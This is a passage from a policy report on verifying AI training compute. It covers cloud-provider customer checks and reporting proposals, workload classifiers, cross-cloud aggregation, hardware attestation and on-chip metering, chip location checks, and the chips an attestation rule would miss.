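2. Make foreign resellers do the same. A reseller rents cloud capacity and rents it on to others. The cloud company would have to drop a foreign reseller within 30 days of receiving evidence that it did not check its customers.
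3. Report large training runs. The report was due within 15 days of any deal that could let a foreign customer train a large model with abilities useful for cyberattacks. Foreign resellers would report to the American company, which would pass the report on within 30 days of the deal.
4. Restrict accounts on request. The Secretary of Commerce could order limits on customers from a particular country, or on particular people, for up to a year at a time.

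Unlike the later proposal for developers' quarterly reports, the cloud proposal specifically listed the estimated number of operations and the type of accelerator, along with the expected start and end dates. Cloud companies would also report how the customer protected its model's weights and any thefts of the weights in the past four years, which they could learn only by asking the customer.

The proposal left the size of a "large" model to later rules. If the threshold had been 10²⁵ operations, and the hypothetical developer had been a foreign company that signed its GPU contract with an American cloud company on 15 February, the report would have been due on 2 March, a day after pre-training began. At the earlier price of $1.80 per chip-hour, the 60-day contract was worth about $7.8 million. The maximum civil fine was $250,000 or twice the value of the deal, whichever was greater, so the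 cloud company could have been fined up to about $15.6 million for not reporting.

The proposal had two large gaps. Cloud companies would not have had to verify American customers or report their training runs, and foreign subsidiaries of American cloud companies would not have counted as American providers. If such a subsidiary owned the GPUs in Finland, the proposal would have covered the subsidiary only if it counted as a reseller of its parent's services.

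### Objections and current status

The Commerce Department received 21 comments when it asked about customer checks in 2021. Most commenters were concerned about the cost, and some argued that skilled hackers would get around identity checks. Others warned that foreign customers would move to cloud companies outside the United States if the government could restrict their accounts, and some wanted the checks to respect European privacy law. The comments were about hackers because the plan did not include AI reports until 2023. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) mentions similar criticism from a committee that advises the president on telecommunications security.

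The objections are much weaker against a rule that covers only very large customers, because nobody rents 3,000 GPUs for two months with a stolen credit card, as a hacker can do with one server.

The department has not finalized the rule. The training reports lost their legal basis when President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110. The identification duties rest on the 2021 order, which a March 2026 notice on GovInfo still lists among the steps presidents have taken against cyberattacks from abroad, so the department could probably finish that half of the rule without a new order.

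Congress may also give the Bureau of Industry and Security power over cloud access, which export law does not yet cover directly. The Remote Access Security Act would let the bureau regulate remote use of advanced chips where national security or foreign policy is at stake. The bill was still before Congress in summer 2026 (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026, *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*). It will lapse if it does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

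The bureau already has two narrower powers, but neither creates a general duty to report computing. It can attach limits on cloud customers to chip export licences. Americans may also need a licence to help train a model if they know the work supports weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence for an organisation based in a country under an American arms embargo.

### Checking only the largest customers

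*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) had already proposed a narrower scheme, which covered domestic as well as foreign customers. A cloud company would check only customers whose total computing operations passed a threshold, set at first around the training compute of leading models such as GPT-4. These checks would go deeper, covering the customer's directors, owners and purpose. The company would report customers that matched a high-risk profile set by the government, for example because they were on an export blacklist or the source of their money was unclear.

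Egan and Heim argue that such customers are easy to notice, because orders worth tens of millions of dollars go through a sales team and large numbers of chips must be reserved in advance. For a customer that buys a little at a time, the cloud provider would keep a running total of chip-hours, with warnings at, for example, 50% and 80% of the threshold. A customer that reached the threshold without passing the checks would lose access.

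The scheme is modeled on bank reporting, which had a discouraging early history. American banks largely ignored their reporting duties from 1972 until 1985, when regulators fined the Bank of Boston $500,000. Reporting then rose sharply, but so did evasion, as customers split large transactions to stay below the $10,000 reporting threshold.

Heim and colleagues would give cloud companies a larger role. Besides keeping records, the companies would check what customers claimed about their work and cut off those that broke the rules. For example, a cloud company could refuse access to a large cluster until the customer proved that it had notified the government of its training run. To protect privacy, the company might report only when it had reasonable grounds to suspect a violation. The authority would then have fewer reports to review, but cloud companies would have to decide whether to report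 their most valuable customers.

### What cloud companies already log

Heim and colleagues studied the privacy policies of large and small cloud companies and interviewed six providers. The table summarises what they found.

| Record | Do cloud companies have it? | Can the customer falsify it? |
|---|---|---|
| Name, address, payment details, internet addresses | Yes | Much of it |
| Type and number of chips, hours of use | Yes, for billing | Hardly or not at all |
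| Power draw, traffic between machines | Yes, for maintenance | Partly, usually at a cost in speed |
| How busy each chip and its memory are | Some do | Partly, usually at a cost in speed |
| Code, training data and settings | No | Not applicable |

The network layout shows which of a customer's machines could have worked on the same model, since chips need fast links to share a large training run. Traffic in and out of the site helps distinguish pre-training from running a chatbot, because a chatbot exchanges data with its users all day while pre-training needs little contact with the outside.

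Without opening the customer's work, the cloud company can't see what data a job uses, which model it belongs to or whether it continues an earlier job. Cloud companies normally look at customers' code and data only when the customer permits it, when the law requires it or when they need to keep their machines running. When customers rent whole machines and install all the software themselves, the company may also lose the chip-level figures, though it still controls the network.

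### Recognising AI training from the logs

A cloud company could also use its logs to work out what kind of job a customer is running. Researchers have trained classifiers (programs that sort jobs into types) on the MIT Supercloud Dataset, which contains technical records of more than 3,000 jobs on accelerators. Heim and colleagues report that these classifiers reached 95% accuracy at distinguishing AI workloads across ten model designs. Ansari makes the stronger claim that they identified AI training with the same accuracy, but limits this to cooperative settings. Nobody has systematically tested the classifiers on customers who disguise their work.

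Even with honest customers, the accuracy could be lower in a commercial cloud, because the researchers mostly ran the jobs themselves on a small range of hardware. An error rate of 5% is also high when few jobs need to be reported. Suppose a cloud company runs 1,000 large jobs a year and 20 of them are training runs that it should report. A classifier that is right 95% of the time about both kinds of job would find 19 of the 20 but also flag 49 others, so more than two thirds of its alarms would be false.

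Newer training methods probably make the task harder. Heim and colleagues expected large training runs in 2024 to keep tens of thousands of chips steadily busy. In reinforcement learning, chips can spend much of their time generating answers, as they do when running a chatbot for users. A classifier tuned to pre-training could therefore mistake the hypothetical developer's May job for a chatbot service.

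Classifiers are more useful for checking what customers say about their jobs. In the process that Heim and colleagues outline, customers with enough connected chips for a very large run declare the purpose of each large job. The classifier checks these declarations, and staff follow up when the result is uncertain. A customer could still disguise a job, for instance by leaving chips partly idle, but this gets expensive on a run that costs tens of millions of dollars.

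### What the host of the 3,000 GPUs can tell

The cloud company's bill for pre-training covers 4.32 million chip-hours. If the company measures utilisation, it gets a total well below the EU threshold. It has no record of the 2,000 chips at the developer's own site. It also doesn't know that the January job (synthetic data) and the May job (reinforcement learning) were for the same model.

The company could add up everything this customer rented between January and May, but the answer would depend on how it estimated utilisation:

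| | Pre-training only | All three jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Chip-hours | 4.32 million | 8.06 million |
| Operations at measured utilisation | 6.2 × 10²⁴ | 8.9 × 10²⁴ |
| Operations if it assumes 40% throughout | 6.2 × 10²⁴ | 1.16 × 10²⁵ |
| Most the chips could have done at 16 bits | 1.56 × 10²⁵ | 2.9 × 10²⁵ |

The true total for the model is 1.07 × 10²⁵. If the cloud company uses measured utilisation, its estimate is below the threshold because it omits the work done on the developer's own chips. If it assumes 40% utilisation, its estimate is above the threshold, but only because two of the jobs ran at 20% and the resulting overcount happens to be larger than the omitted work. Customers also use rented chips for experiments, and Egan and Heim note that a developer's total use could be two to four times the compute of the final training run.

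The cloud company therefore can't determine whether the model passed 10²⁵, but it can notice early that the customer might reach that threshold. At measured utilisation, the customer's running total reaches 50% of the threshold on about 3 April and 80% on about 8 May. A rule could require the company to ask at the 50% mark whether the work is for a model that will pass the threshold, and whether other sites are involved. The model passes 10²⁵ on about 11 May, so an honest answer would come about five weeks beforehand.

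### Auditing what each customer received

Avellar and Grunewald propose "compute provisioning audits" to check such totals. They have in mind a possible future rule under which foreign cloud companies could buy American chips only if they limited how much computing they sold to customers outside the United States. The cloud company would take four steps:

1. It collects its allocation logs and bills for each customer, along with any records of utilisation or power draw.
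2. It calculates the operations with the hardware formula. If it has no measured utilisation, it uses a standard figure or an estimate based on power draw.
3. It adds up each customer's jobs and compares the result with the total chip-hours it billed.
4. It reports each customer's total to the Bureau of Industry and Security or an approved auditor twice a year.

These audits work well for a cap on sales, because they measure the total per customer that the cap would limit. They work less well for a threshold for models, because one customer may train several models or use several hosts. They also come too late to give warning, since the hypothetical developer finishes its last job on 25 May and a report on the first half of the year could not arrive before July.

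Avellar and Grunewald think the audits could start within about a year. They rate the audits as moderately effective, because a sophisticated customer could still evade them. The United States would also have to set up a system for approving auditors.

### Adding up one developer's use across clouds

A developer can stay below a threshold at every cloud company by dividing its work among them. Heim and colleagues think this is impractical for the most advanced models, because each generation needs about ten times as much training compute as the last. If the threshold were just above today's models, a developer would have to split the training of a next-generation model among more than ten companies, and few companies have enough chips to take part.

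This is convincing for very large runs. A run the size of Grok-3's, at 4.6 × 10²⁶ operations, would need more than 46 hosts to keep each below 10²⁵. But a model just over the threshold needs only two hosts, and the hypothetical developer kept its cloud company below 10²⁵ without trying to.

Heim and colleagues also want cloud companies to estimate the computing speed available to each customer. This would help catch a developer that trains on one cloud for a few weeks and then moves to another. The 3,000 GPUs would perform 9.3 × 10²⁴ operations in 90 days at 40% utilisation, so their speed alone is a reason to ask questions.

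Cloud companies could compare their customer lists, as American banks share information to detect fraud. Egan and Heim warn that competition law may limit what rivals can tell each other, and ask the government to publish guidance. As a precedent, American competition authorities have said that a well-designed system for sharing information about cyber threats is unlikely to cause competition problems. The companies could also use private set intersection, a cryptographic method that lets two parties find the names on both their lists without revealing the rest.

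A simpler solution is for every cloud company to report to the authority, which would add up the figures. The authority would issue an identification number for each large model when the developer first reported it, and the developer would give that number to every host. In the example, the authority could compare the cloud company's 8.06 million chip-hours with the three GPU lines on the developer's form. A developer that wanted to hide a run would not ask for a number, so hosts would also have to report large customers that did not provide one.

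Such a register needs a lower reporting threshold for hosts than for models. Suppose each cloud company reported every customer that received at least 10²⁴ operations in a year. On the hypothetical GPUs at 40% utilisation, that is about 700,000 chip-hours, or $1.25 million at the earlier price. To hide a run of 10²⁵ operations within one year, a developer would need more than ten cloud companies. The authority would also receive reports on many customers that don't train models, which is acceptable if each report contains only the customer's identity, the model number, the types of chip and the hours.

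### Resellers, small clouds and developers with their own chips

When a cloud company sells through a reseller, its records may list only the reseller. If the hypothetical developer had rented its GPUs in equal shares through three resellers, the cloud company would have seen three customers using 1.44 million chip-hours each during pre-training. Network traffic could still reveal the connection, because machines rented to three apparently separate customers would be constantly exchanging data. The American proposal sensibly required resellers to identify their customers, and it let American resellers save money by adopting their supplier's identification programme.

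Egan and Heim expected their checks to affect only a few cloud companies, mostly well-resourced ones such as Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Oracle. A rule with a threshold of 10²⁵ operations would affect more companies, including smaller ones. About 3,200 of the hypothetical GPUs could perform that many operations in 90 days at 40% utilisation, and a small company that specialises in renting GPUs can own 3,200. It would need about 32,000 to perform 10²⁶ operations in the same time.

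Heim and colleagues worry that the cost of compliance could keep small companies out of the market and strengthen the largest ones. A short report based on billing records should be cheap for any cloud company, but a workload classifier would not be, so a rule should not require small clouds to run one. They should still have to report, though, because developers that wanted to avoid attention would otherwise rent from them.

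A developer that owns its chips has no independent host. The hypothetical developer owns only some of its chips, but companies such as Google and Meta have large data centres of their own. Heim and colleagues want their rules to cover computing that a company supplies to itself, though they recognise that such a company has little reason to expose its own violations. They have similar doubts about cloud companies with close financial ties to a developer, such as Microsoft with OpenAI and Amazon with Anthropic. They suggest whistleblower schemes and more outside scrutiny for these cases. For a developer's own site, the authority would need other evidence, such as energy records or inspections.

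### The five tests applied to cloud reports

Any cloud company can report chip types and hours, whether it rents out GPUs, TPUs or Ascend chips. Workload classifiers are less widely available, because a company may need to retrain them for each type of hardware and whenever training methods change.

Cloud companies already record customers' computing use, but their records of customers' identities are less complete. Commenters told the Commerce Department that cloud companies collected no standard set of information before opening an account, though they normally required an email address and a payment method. Checking who ultimately owns a customer would be new work for many cloud companies. Egan and Heim expect large customers to have ownership information ready, because their banks also ask for it.

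Cloud reports are most valuable as an outside check on developers. The cloud company and the developer both have the invoices, so both would have to lie to hide the chip-hours. This check is weaker when the cloud company has invested in the developer, and it does not exist for chips the developer owns.

Chip-hours reveal little, but a list of who rents how many chips is commercially sensitive. The American proposal would also have sent foreign customers' payment details and login addresses to the United States government. It would have let American officials restrict accounts by country, leaving those customers dependent on the officials even if the chips they rented had no special functions.

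How many staff a regulator needs depends mainly on how many customers the rule covers. Checking every foreign customer would be closer to supervising banks, and the 2024 federal budget set aside $229 million for the American agency that fights money laundering, including funding for 350 staff. A few officials could probably handle reports limited to customers above 10²⁴ operations, because each customer would add only a few lines to the spreadsheet they already keep for developers.

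## Reports signed by the chip itself

Only the hypothetical developer keeps records of the 2,000 accelerators at its own site. A signed statement from each chip could be a second source, if the developer couldn't alter it. Many accelerators already sign statements, but they do so because cloud customers wanted assurance that a rented machine was genuine and that the cloud company couldn't read their data. Chip makers responded with trusted execution environments (TEEs), areas of a chip that the hardware isolates from everything else on the machine, including the owner's software. Through a process called attestation, the chip signs a statement that lets the customer check remotely that the chip is genuine and the isolation is in place.

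### From the factory key to the signed reply

Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, explains the mechanism for readers who don't work on hardware. It has five steps:

1. A key set at manufacture. The manufacturer fuses a unique secret key into the chip and issues a certificate that vouches for it. Software cannot read the key.
2. A measured start-up. A chip loads its software in stages. The hardware calculates a hash of each stage, a short code that changes if anyone alters the software, and adds it to a record that later software can't erase.
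3. A challenge. The person checking (the verifier) sends the chip a random number that nobody has used before.
4. A signed reply. The chip signs the record together with the random number. Because the number is new, an operator can't reuse an old reply from a chip that it has since sold.
5. A check against reference values. The verifier confirms the signature and the certificates, then compares the hashes with the vendor's list of correct ones.

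Nvidia's *Architecture Overview* calls the correct hashes "golden" measurements and describes two ways to make the comparison. Nvidia's cloud service can do it and return a signed result, or customers can run the verifying software themselves.

On Nvidia's current systems, the GPU's protected environment depends on a second protected environment in the ordinary processor (CPU) beside it. Intel (2026) therefore prefers a combined reply from both for confidential work. A simpler reply may be enough for reporting, because Nvidia also lets GPUs attest outside confidential mode. A developer could then prove which chips it has without changing how it trains its models.

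### What the reply proves

Intel runs a verification service for its own CPUs and Nvidia's GPUs, and its documentation includes a sample reply for two Nvidia Blackwell GPUs. For each GPU, the reply gives the model, a unique number, the driver and firmware versions, and the result of the check against the reference values. It also shows that secure boot, which blocks unauthorised firmware, was on. The sample has no field for operations performed, running time, utilisation, number format or location.

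Attestation could therefore support only some of the inputs to the hardware formula. For the 3,000 rented GPUs, the unique numbers would confirm that there are 3,000 different chips, and the authority could use the chip model to look up their peak speed. Running time is harder to confirm, because hourly challenges would show only that the chips were switched on at those moments. The chips could have been idle, so the challenges would not help the authority check utilisation.

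Intel's service accepts at most eight GPUs per request, so checking all 3,000 would take 375 requests, which is easy to automate. But the replies would not show whether the GPUs had trained one model together or ten models separately, and they would not cover another 1,000 GPUs if the operator had left them off its list. O'Gara and colleagues warn that operators can report selectively unless the authority knows which chips belong to a cluster.

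In some set-ups the reply also covers the customer's software. Gloria Z gives the example of someone who rents a Nitro Enclave, Amazon's version of a protected environment, and confirms that it is running exactly the program they supplied. An authority could similarly approve a logging program and ask developers to prove that they were running an unaltered copy. Experts would have to read the program before the authority approved it, because a hash identifies software without showing what it does. The program would also need trustworthy figures from the accelerators, which current chips don't provide.

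### The main vendors in late 2026

| Vendor | Does the accelerator attest? | Does it work across many chips? | Who can verify it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Yes, on the Hopper, Blackwell and Rubin generations | Yes, up to a rack of 72 GPUs, with a method for several machines | Anyone, using reference values from Nvidia |
| AMD | Yes, on recent Instinct GPUs | AMD advertises it for a rack of 72 GPUs | AMD's brochures do not specify |
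| Intel | Its CPUs do; unclear for Gaudi, its own accelerator | Its service checks up to eight Nvidia GPUs at a time | Customers of Intel's service, which relies on Nvidia for the GPUs |
| Google TPU | The TPU platform does, through a security chip | Yes, between servers inside Google | Google; it plans to let outside experts inspect the evidence |
| Amazon Trainium | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
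| Huawei Ascend | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |

Nvidia has the most detailed public documentation, and its products have changed quickly. In April 2026 Ansari still described confidential computing on GPUs as limited to single chips, citing a paper from a year earlier. Nvidia now advertises it across a whole Vera Rubin NVL72 rack. At a conference in June, Nertney and Gilson (2026), two Nvidia engineers, presented a method for several machines and discussed the difficulty of attesting dozens of GPUs, CPUs and switches as one system. The 3,000 GPUs would fill 42 of these racks, so proving that they all worked on the same job would be a much larger version of this problem.

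AMD has moved in the same direction, so Ansari's observation that its protection sat mainly on the CPU is now out of date. AMD (2026), in a May brochure for its MI350P card, lists identity and attestation functions that verify the GPU is authentic. For the larger MI455X, AMD (2026) adds attestation while the chip is running, encrypted links and secure operation across many GPUs. These sales brochures don't include a sample attestation reply or explain how an outsider would check one. Customers have had little time to test the claims, since AMD expected large deliveries only in the second half of 2026 (*Most Powerful Rack-scale AI Infrastructure*).

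Intel's main role is on the CPU side. Intel's *Confidential Computing* describes a secure channel from Intel CPUs to any vendor's accelerators that use PCIe, the standard connection inside servers. By default, Intel's verification service forwards the GPU's evidence to Nvidia. Intel can also run the check itself, but it still gets the reference values and certificate status from Nvidia, so neither option gives an authority a fully independent check on Nvidia.

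Google's system is harder to classify. Its root of trust is Titan, a security chip on the same circuit board as the main processor, according to Google Cloud's *Titanium hardware security architecture at Google*. Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) explains how servers with TPUs use Titan to check one another against Google's internal reference values before they exchange users' personal data. Google publishes hashes of the software and had an outside auditor review the design. But until Google lets outsiders inspect the evidence itself, an authority would have to trust the company's account of the result, as it does with an ordinary report.

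Amazon's Nitro Enclaves can attest software on a server, but that does not mean a Trainium chip can sign anything. Petrie and colleagues mention that in 2025 Amazon was working on network cards that could encrypt all traffic between its servers, which would help attest a cluster. A reply from Huawei's Ascend would presumably depend on reference values from Huawei, just as Nvidia's depends on values from Nvidia. Rule-writers should ask Amazon and Huawei for a sample reply before drafting a duty that relies on one.

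Gloria Z is optimistic that commercial demand will produce much of the technology needed. AI companies want to prove to users that their data is private, which requires attestation that works on large models and that outsiders can audit. The expansion of attestation from single chips to racks supports this argument. However, a privacy service has to protect users from a cloud company that might look at their data, while a compute report has to withstand tampering by an operator who owns the chips and may have months to work on them. The poor security record of protected environments therefore matters more for compute reports. Gloria Z considers the lack of ways to audit the hardware itself the biggest problem.

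### Standards for comparing replies

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes technical standards for the internet, has produced the closest thing to a common language. Its remote attestation architecture, RATS, defines each party's role. In a compute report, the chip would be the "attester" and the authority acting on the result would be the "relying party". The "verifier" between them could be the vendor, the authority or a contractor. The vendor would normally be the "endorser", which vouches for the chip's keys.

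Nvidia's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* uses these roles for the company's networking products. Nvidia shares the reference values for these products in CoRIM, a common format, so that other organisations can build their own verifiers. For GPUs, Nvidia returns its attestation results as Entity Attestation Tokens, another standard format.

DMTF, an industry body that sets standards for managing computer equipment, publishes a second standard, SPDM, which sets out how to ask a hardware component for its certificates and signed measurements. Nvidia uses it for parts of the switches that connect its GPUs. *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a user's post on Nvidia's developer forum, describes the same process on a Hopper GPU. AMD helped develop another standard, TDISP, which covers how a protected virtual machine works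 with an attached device such as an accelerator.

With these standards, one program could read replies from several vendors, but the contents could still differ. In Intel's sample, the GPU's model and unique number have standard names, while most other field names begin with "x-nvidia". Nertney and Gilson also report inconsistent implementations and gaps in the standards for deciding which results to accept. They are still working on how to tie separate components together so that nobody can swap one for another or forward a challenge to a genuine chip elsewhere.

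Regulators who wanted signed operation counts would need a standard field for them, tied to a single definition of an operation. Otherwise two vendors could sign different totals for identical work.

### Three ways to count operations on the chip

O'Gara and colleagues say a signed count would require a meter in a protected area of the chip and a pair of matching keys. The chip's owner would give the public key to the authority before measurement starts, and the chip would sign each reading with the secret key. Ansari compares three designs for such a meter.

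| Design | How it would count | What exists | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapted performance counters | Counters already on the chip, with new logic to protect them | Unprotected counters on Nvidia's H100 | Lowest, since the counters are already there |
| Licence blocks | Thousands of small circuits that use up a signed allowance | A detailed circuit design | Less than 1% of an H100's transistors |
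| Guarantee processor (FlexHEG) | A second processor that monitors everything going in and out | A design on paper | An extra processor and a sealed enclosure; effect on speed unknown |

The H100's counters track operations, instructions, memory use, power and traffic to other chips. A manufacturer could add logic that stops the chip when it reaches a maximum set by a licence. Ansari considers this design the weakest against cheating, but suitable for domestic regulation where operators cooperate.

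The licence blocks come from a design by James Petrie. Each block controls a piece of circuitry that the chip needs to work, and holds an allowance that shrinks as the chip computes. When the allowance runs out, the block stops its part of the chip until it receives a new signed licence. A block takes up to 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks need at most 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion on an H100. Each block is physically exposed, but an attacker would have to defeat a large number of them.

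This works like a prepaid electricity meter. From the licences issued, the authority would know the most computing each chip could have done, but not whether the owner had used the full allowance. The same circuits would work as an off-switch, which makes it much harder to persuade other countries to accept this design than a counter.

FlexHEG is the sealed second processor that Petrie and colleagues propose. If anyone tries to open the enclosure, the device erases its secret keys, and its makers could also design it to destroy the accelerator by blowing tiny fuses. A group of these devices could add up the work on one training run without counting any of it twice. This makes FlexHEG the best match for runs across thousands of chips, but it also has the most unsolved problems. All traffic has to pass through one processor, which could slow the accelerator and would be a single point of failure.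 Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible but expect early ones to compromise on security. Reaching a high standard of physical protection could take several years.

None of the three designs exists as a working governance meter. The estimate given earlier was 18 months to four years to develop meters and about four more years for them to spread, so they would not be widespread before 2032. Until then, developers would own many older chips without meters, and a rule requiring signed counts would have to ban or exempt those chips.

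Even a secure meter would count operations without showing what they were for. Ansari describes Yonadav Shavit's proposal to record that as well. Firmware on the chip would save hashes of the model's parameters at intervals during training. Inspectors would later take logs from a sample of chips and check them against the developer's account of the run, repeating some of the work on a cluster that both sides trusted. This could link the operations to a particular model, but Shavit acknowledges that doing this securely and efficiently still needs research.

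### Checking where a chip is

Location checks, which measure how long a chip takes to answer a server, are much closer to practical use. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If a server in Helsinki gets its reply after four milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 1,200 kilometres there and back, so the chip is no more than 600 kilometres away. That rules out China but not Stockholm or St Petersburg. Measurements from several servers narrow the area.

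Real internet traffic is slower than light and takes indirect routes, so verifiers often use typical speeds to get a more precise estimate. Avellar and Grunewald explain that an operator could exploit this by using a fast private fibre line to make a distant chip appear closer, or by delaying its replies to obscure where it is. An attacker who took over one of the servers could falsify the measurements. The method also works only once a chip is installed and connected, so it can't detect a theft during shipping.

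Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the firmware would cost less than $1 million and the servers $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Ansari's total is much lower, at less than $1 million, although both papers cite the same study by Brass and Aarne. The higher figure is safer for a budget. It is still small, because at the price used earlier, $12.5 million would pay for the chip time for only one training run of 10²⁵ operations.

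Researchers have already built a basic version for the H100. Nvidia has confirmed that it is developing its own version as part of optional software for managing fleets of chips. It will reportedly introduce this version on Blackwell. The software estimates a chip's location from the delay in its communication with servers that Nvidia runs, so an authority that used the results would depend on Nvidia for both the chip and the measurement.

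In the United States, the Chip Security Act would require location checks on exported advanced chips. The bill allows any method that is feasible when the law takes effect. It passed the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously in March 2026 and had gone no further when Avellar and Grunewald described it in September. Like the bill on remote access to chips, it will lapse unless it passes before the current Congress ends.

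A location check would support the "site" column on the developer's form. This would be useful to a country that wanted to know what was on its territory, but it matters less under the EU's rule, which counts training wherever it takes place.

### The dispute over back doors and remote control

Chinese officials objected before any such requirement became law. On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia over alleged back doors in the H20, a chip Nvidia designed for the Chinese market to comply with American export limits. The regulator cited calls by American lawmakers for tracking functions in exported chips, and asked Nvidia to explain the risks and provide documents.

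Nvidia replied that its chips have no back doors that would let anyone access or control them remotely. In a blog post a few days later, David Reber, its chief security officer, also rejected built-in "kill switches", calling them a gift to hackers and a threat to trust in American technology. He distinguished them from optional software that the owner controls. Owners can likewise choose whether to install Nvidia's location software.

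The regulator published no technical evidence of a back door, and a function that signs a statement about firmware is not a back door. But the Chinese government could not easily confirm Nvidia's denial, because outsiders can't fully inspect the chip or its firmware. Gloria Z describes this auditability problem, but with a worried customer in place of the government. The American government would have the same problem with a signed report from an Ascend chip.

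Some proposals include remote control. Ansari describes an "offline licensing" scheme in which a GPU would drop to 1% of its performance when its licence expired, and another that would disable chips whose location nobody could verify. Intel already uses similar technology in Intel On Demand, which unlocks features on its processors for a fee. If several governments shared control of the licences, the designers would have to decide what happens when one of them doesn't respond.

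A rule that accepted only attested chips could also give foreign vendors some control over operators, even if the chips had no off-switch. A vendor could put an operator in breach of the law by withdrawing a certificate or no longer supplying reference values, even though the chips still ran normally. The vendor's home government could order it to do so. Nvidia's cloud service also collects the internet address and unique identity of each GPU it checks. Nvidia says it deletes this information when it no longer needs it, but a foreign government may not want a list of the chips in its data centres to leave the country at all.

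Running the verifier locally would reduce the flow of information, and open designs for the root of trust could eventually reduce dependence on vendors. Until then, attestation is safest as an optional form of proof, so that an operator can provide invoices and inventories instead if a vendor's server goes offline.

### The five tests applied to signed reports

Signed reports do worst on availability. No vendor in the table offers a signed count of training operations that an authority could use. Signed identity is more widely available, but a rule requiring it would still exclude older chips and perhaps every Trainium and Ascend chip. The hypothetical developer could comply for its 3,000 GPUs but might have to replace its other 2,000 accelerators.

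Few operators will already have signed replies on file. Those that sell confidential computing check their chips routinely, and others with recent Nvidia GPUs could start doing so with free software. Providing signed proof of a chip's identity is therefore a modest burden, but operators can't provide signed operation counts until manufacturers build the meters.

Attestation is an excellent outside check on a narrow set of facts. Forging a reply from a genuine chip is much harder than altering a spreadsheet, and a counterfeit with a copied serial number could not produce a valid reply. An inspector could therefore use attestation to confirm an inventory. The authority would still need invoices, power records or other evidence to check how heavily the operator had used the chips and to look for undeclared ones.

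The replies reveal nothing about the model or its training data, so they protect secrets better than most paper reports do. The vendor's control is the greater concern, because the authority and the operator would both depend on its keys, reference values and certificates. A government might accept depending on a company subject to its own laws but not on one subject to a rival's.

The staff an authority needs depends on who verifies the reports. Nvidia's service returns a pass or fail, which any official can read, but the authority would be relying on the manufacturer. It would need a few specialists to run its own verifier and keep up with new firmware, revoked certificates and each vendor's format. For an authority that receives 300 short forms a year, those specialists would probably cost more than checking the forms.

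## Registering computing capacity when chips cannot attest

A rule that requires attestation produces no useful report for a chip that cannot sign a statement, or whose statement only its maker can check. Epoch AI's quarterly sales estimates for five accelerator makers give an idea of how much hardware this affects. The table shows the totals of these estimates from 2022 to about October 2025, with computing power in H100-equivalents.

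| Chips | Number sold | H100-equivalents | Share of computing power | Can an outsider check a signed statement? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia Hopper and Blackwell | 8.5 million | 11.1 million | 61% | Yes |
| Google TPU | 5.7 million | 3.1 million | 17% | Not yet |
| Amazon Trainium and Inferentia | 3.5 million | 1.9 million | 10% | Unclear |
| AMD Instinct | 0.8 million | 1.0 million | 6% | AMD advertises it for recent models |
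| Huawei Ascend | 1.3 million | 0.7 million | 4% | Unclear |
| Nvidia A100 and A800 | 1.0 million | 0.3 million | 2% | No |

An attestation rule could therefore miss up to 39% of this computing power. The figure is rough. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* says that most of its estimates could be off by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction, and that its Amazon estimates are the least certain. The data for the last quarter are also incomplete. By April 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) put Google's TPUs at almost 4 million H100-equivalents.

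### Who owns the chips that an attestation rule would miss

Old chips are the smallest group, and their share is shrinking because the world's total capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year. But a developer that wants to avoid attention doesn't need many of them. About 10,000 A100s, or 1% of those Nvidia has sold since 2022, could perform 10²⁵ operations in 90 days at 40% utilisation.

If a rule required signed operation counts, every accelerator now in use would count as unable to attest. If all new chips had meters from a certain date and growth continued at the same pace, chips without meters would make up about 30% of the total after one year and 9% after two. That 9% would still include all the machines that trained today's most advanced models.

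In-house designs are a much larger group. Google and Amazon still own nearly all the accelerators they have designed, so a signed statement from a TPU in a Google data centre is Google vouching for itself. This will change a little as Google sells TPUs to outside customers. Epoch AI's *Methodology* mentions plans to sell them to Anthropic and other customers.

Which chips count as foreign depends on the regulator's country. Epoch AI assigns all Ascend chips to Chinese customers because it has found no evidence of significant sales elsewhere, so an American regulator would rarely encounter one at home. A Chinese regulator would have the same problem with Nvidia's chips that an American regulator would have with Ascend chips. An EU regulator would depend on foreign vendors for every chip in the table.

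Epoch AI's figures leave out consumer graphics cards and smaller chip makers. Developers rarely use consumer cards for the largest runs today, but Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, warn that this could change if someone found an efficient way to pool them, as cryptocurrency miners have done. They expect whistleblowers or intelligence agencies to notice a very large pool. Monitoring every consumer card would seriously intrude on private homes, so a rule should count these cards only where someone has installed thousands of them together.

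### What open hardware changes

Open hardware means chip designs that anyone can read, use and change. The best-known example is RISC-V, an open standard for the basic instructions that a processor carries out. A company can build an accelerator around RISC-V without publishing the rest of the chip's design, and the standard does not by itself give the chip a root of trust.

OpenTitan and Caliptra are open designs for the root of trust. Ansari notes that Petrie and colleagues recommend such designs for their sealed second processor. Open designs would help with disputes like the one over Nvidia's H20, because Chinese engineers could check the design for a back door themselves.

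They would still have to confirm that the factory built what the design shows. Petrie and colleagues therefore want all the states involved to be able to monitor the supply chain for these parts. Scher and Thiergart add that a hidden weakness could come from any company in the chain, including the chip's designer, its manufacturer and its memory supplier. They also point out that open processors are far slower than the best AI hardware. The open part would therefore probably be a small security component next to a closed accelerator.

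The larger problem for a reporting rule is that manufacturers can leave the open component out. A government can block imports of chips without it, but has no control over chips that another country makes and uses at home. Open designs make attestation easier to trust and cheaper for a small vendor to add, but they don't guarantee that anyone will file a report.

### Registering sites by capacity

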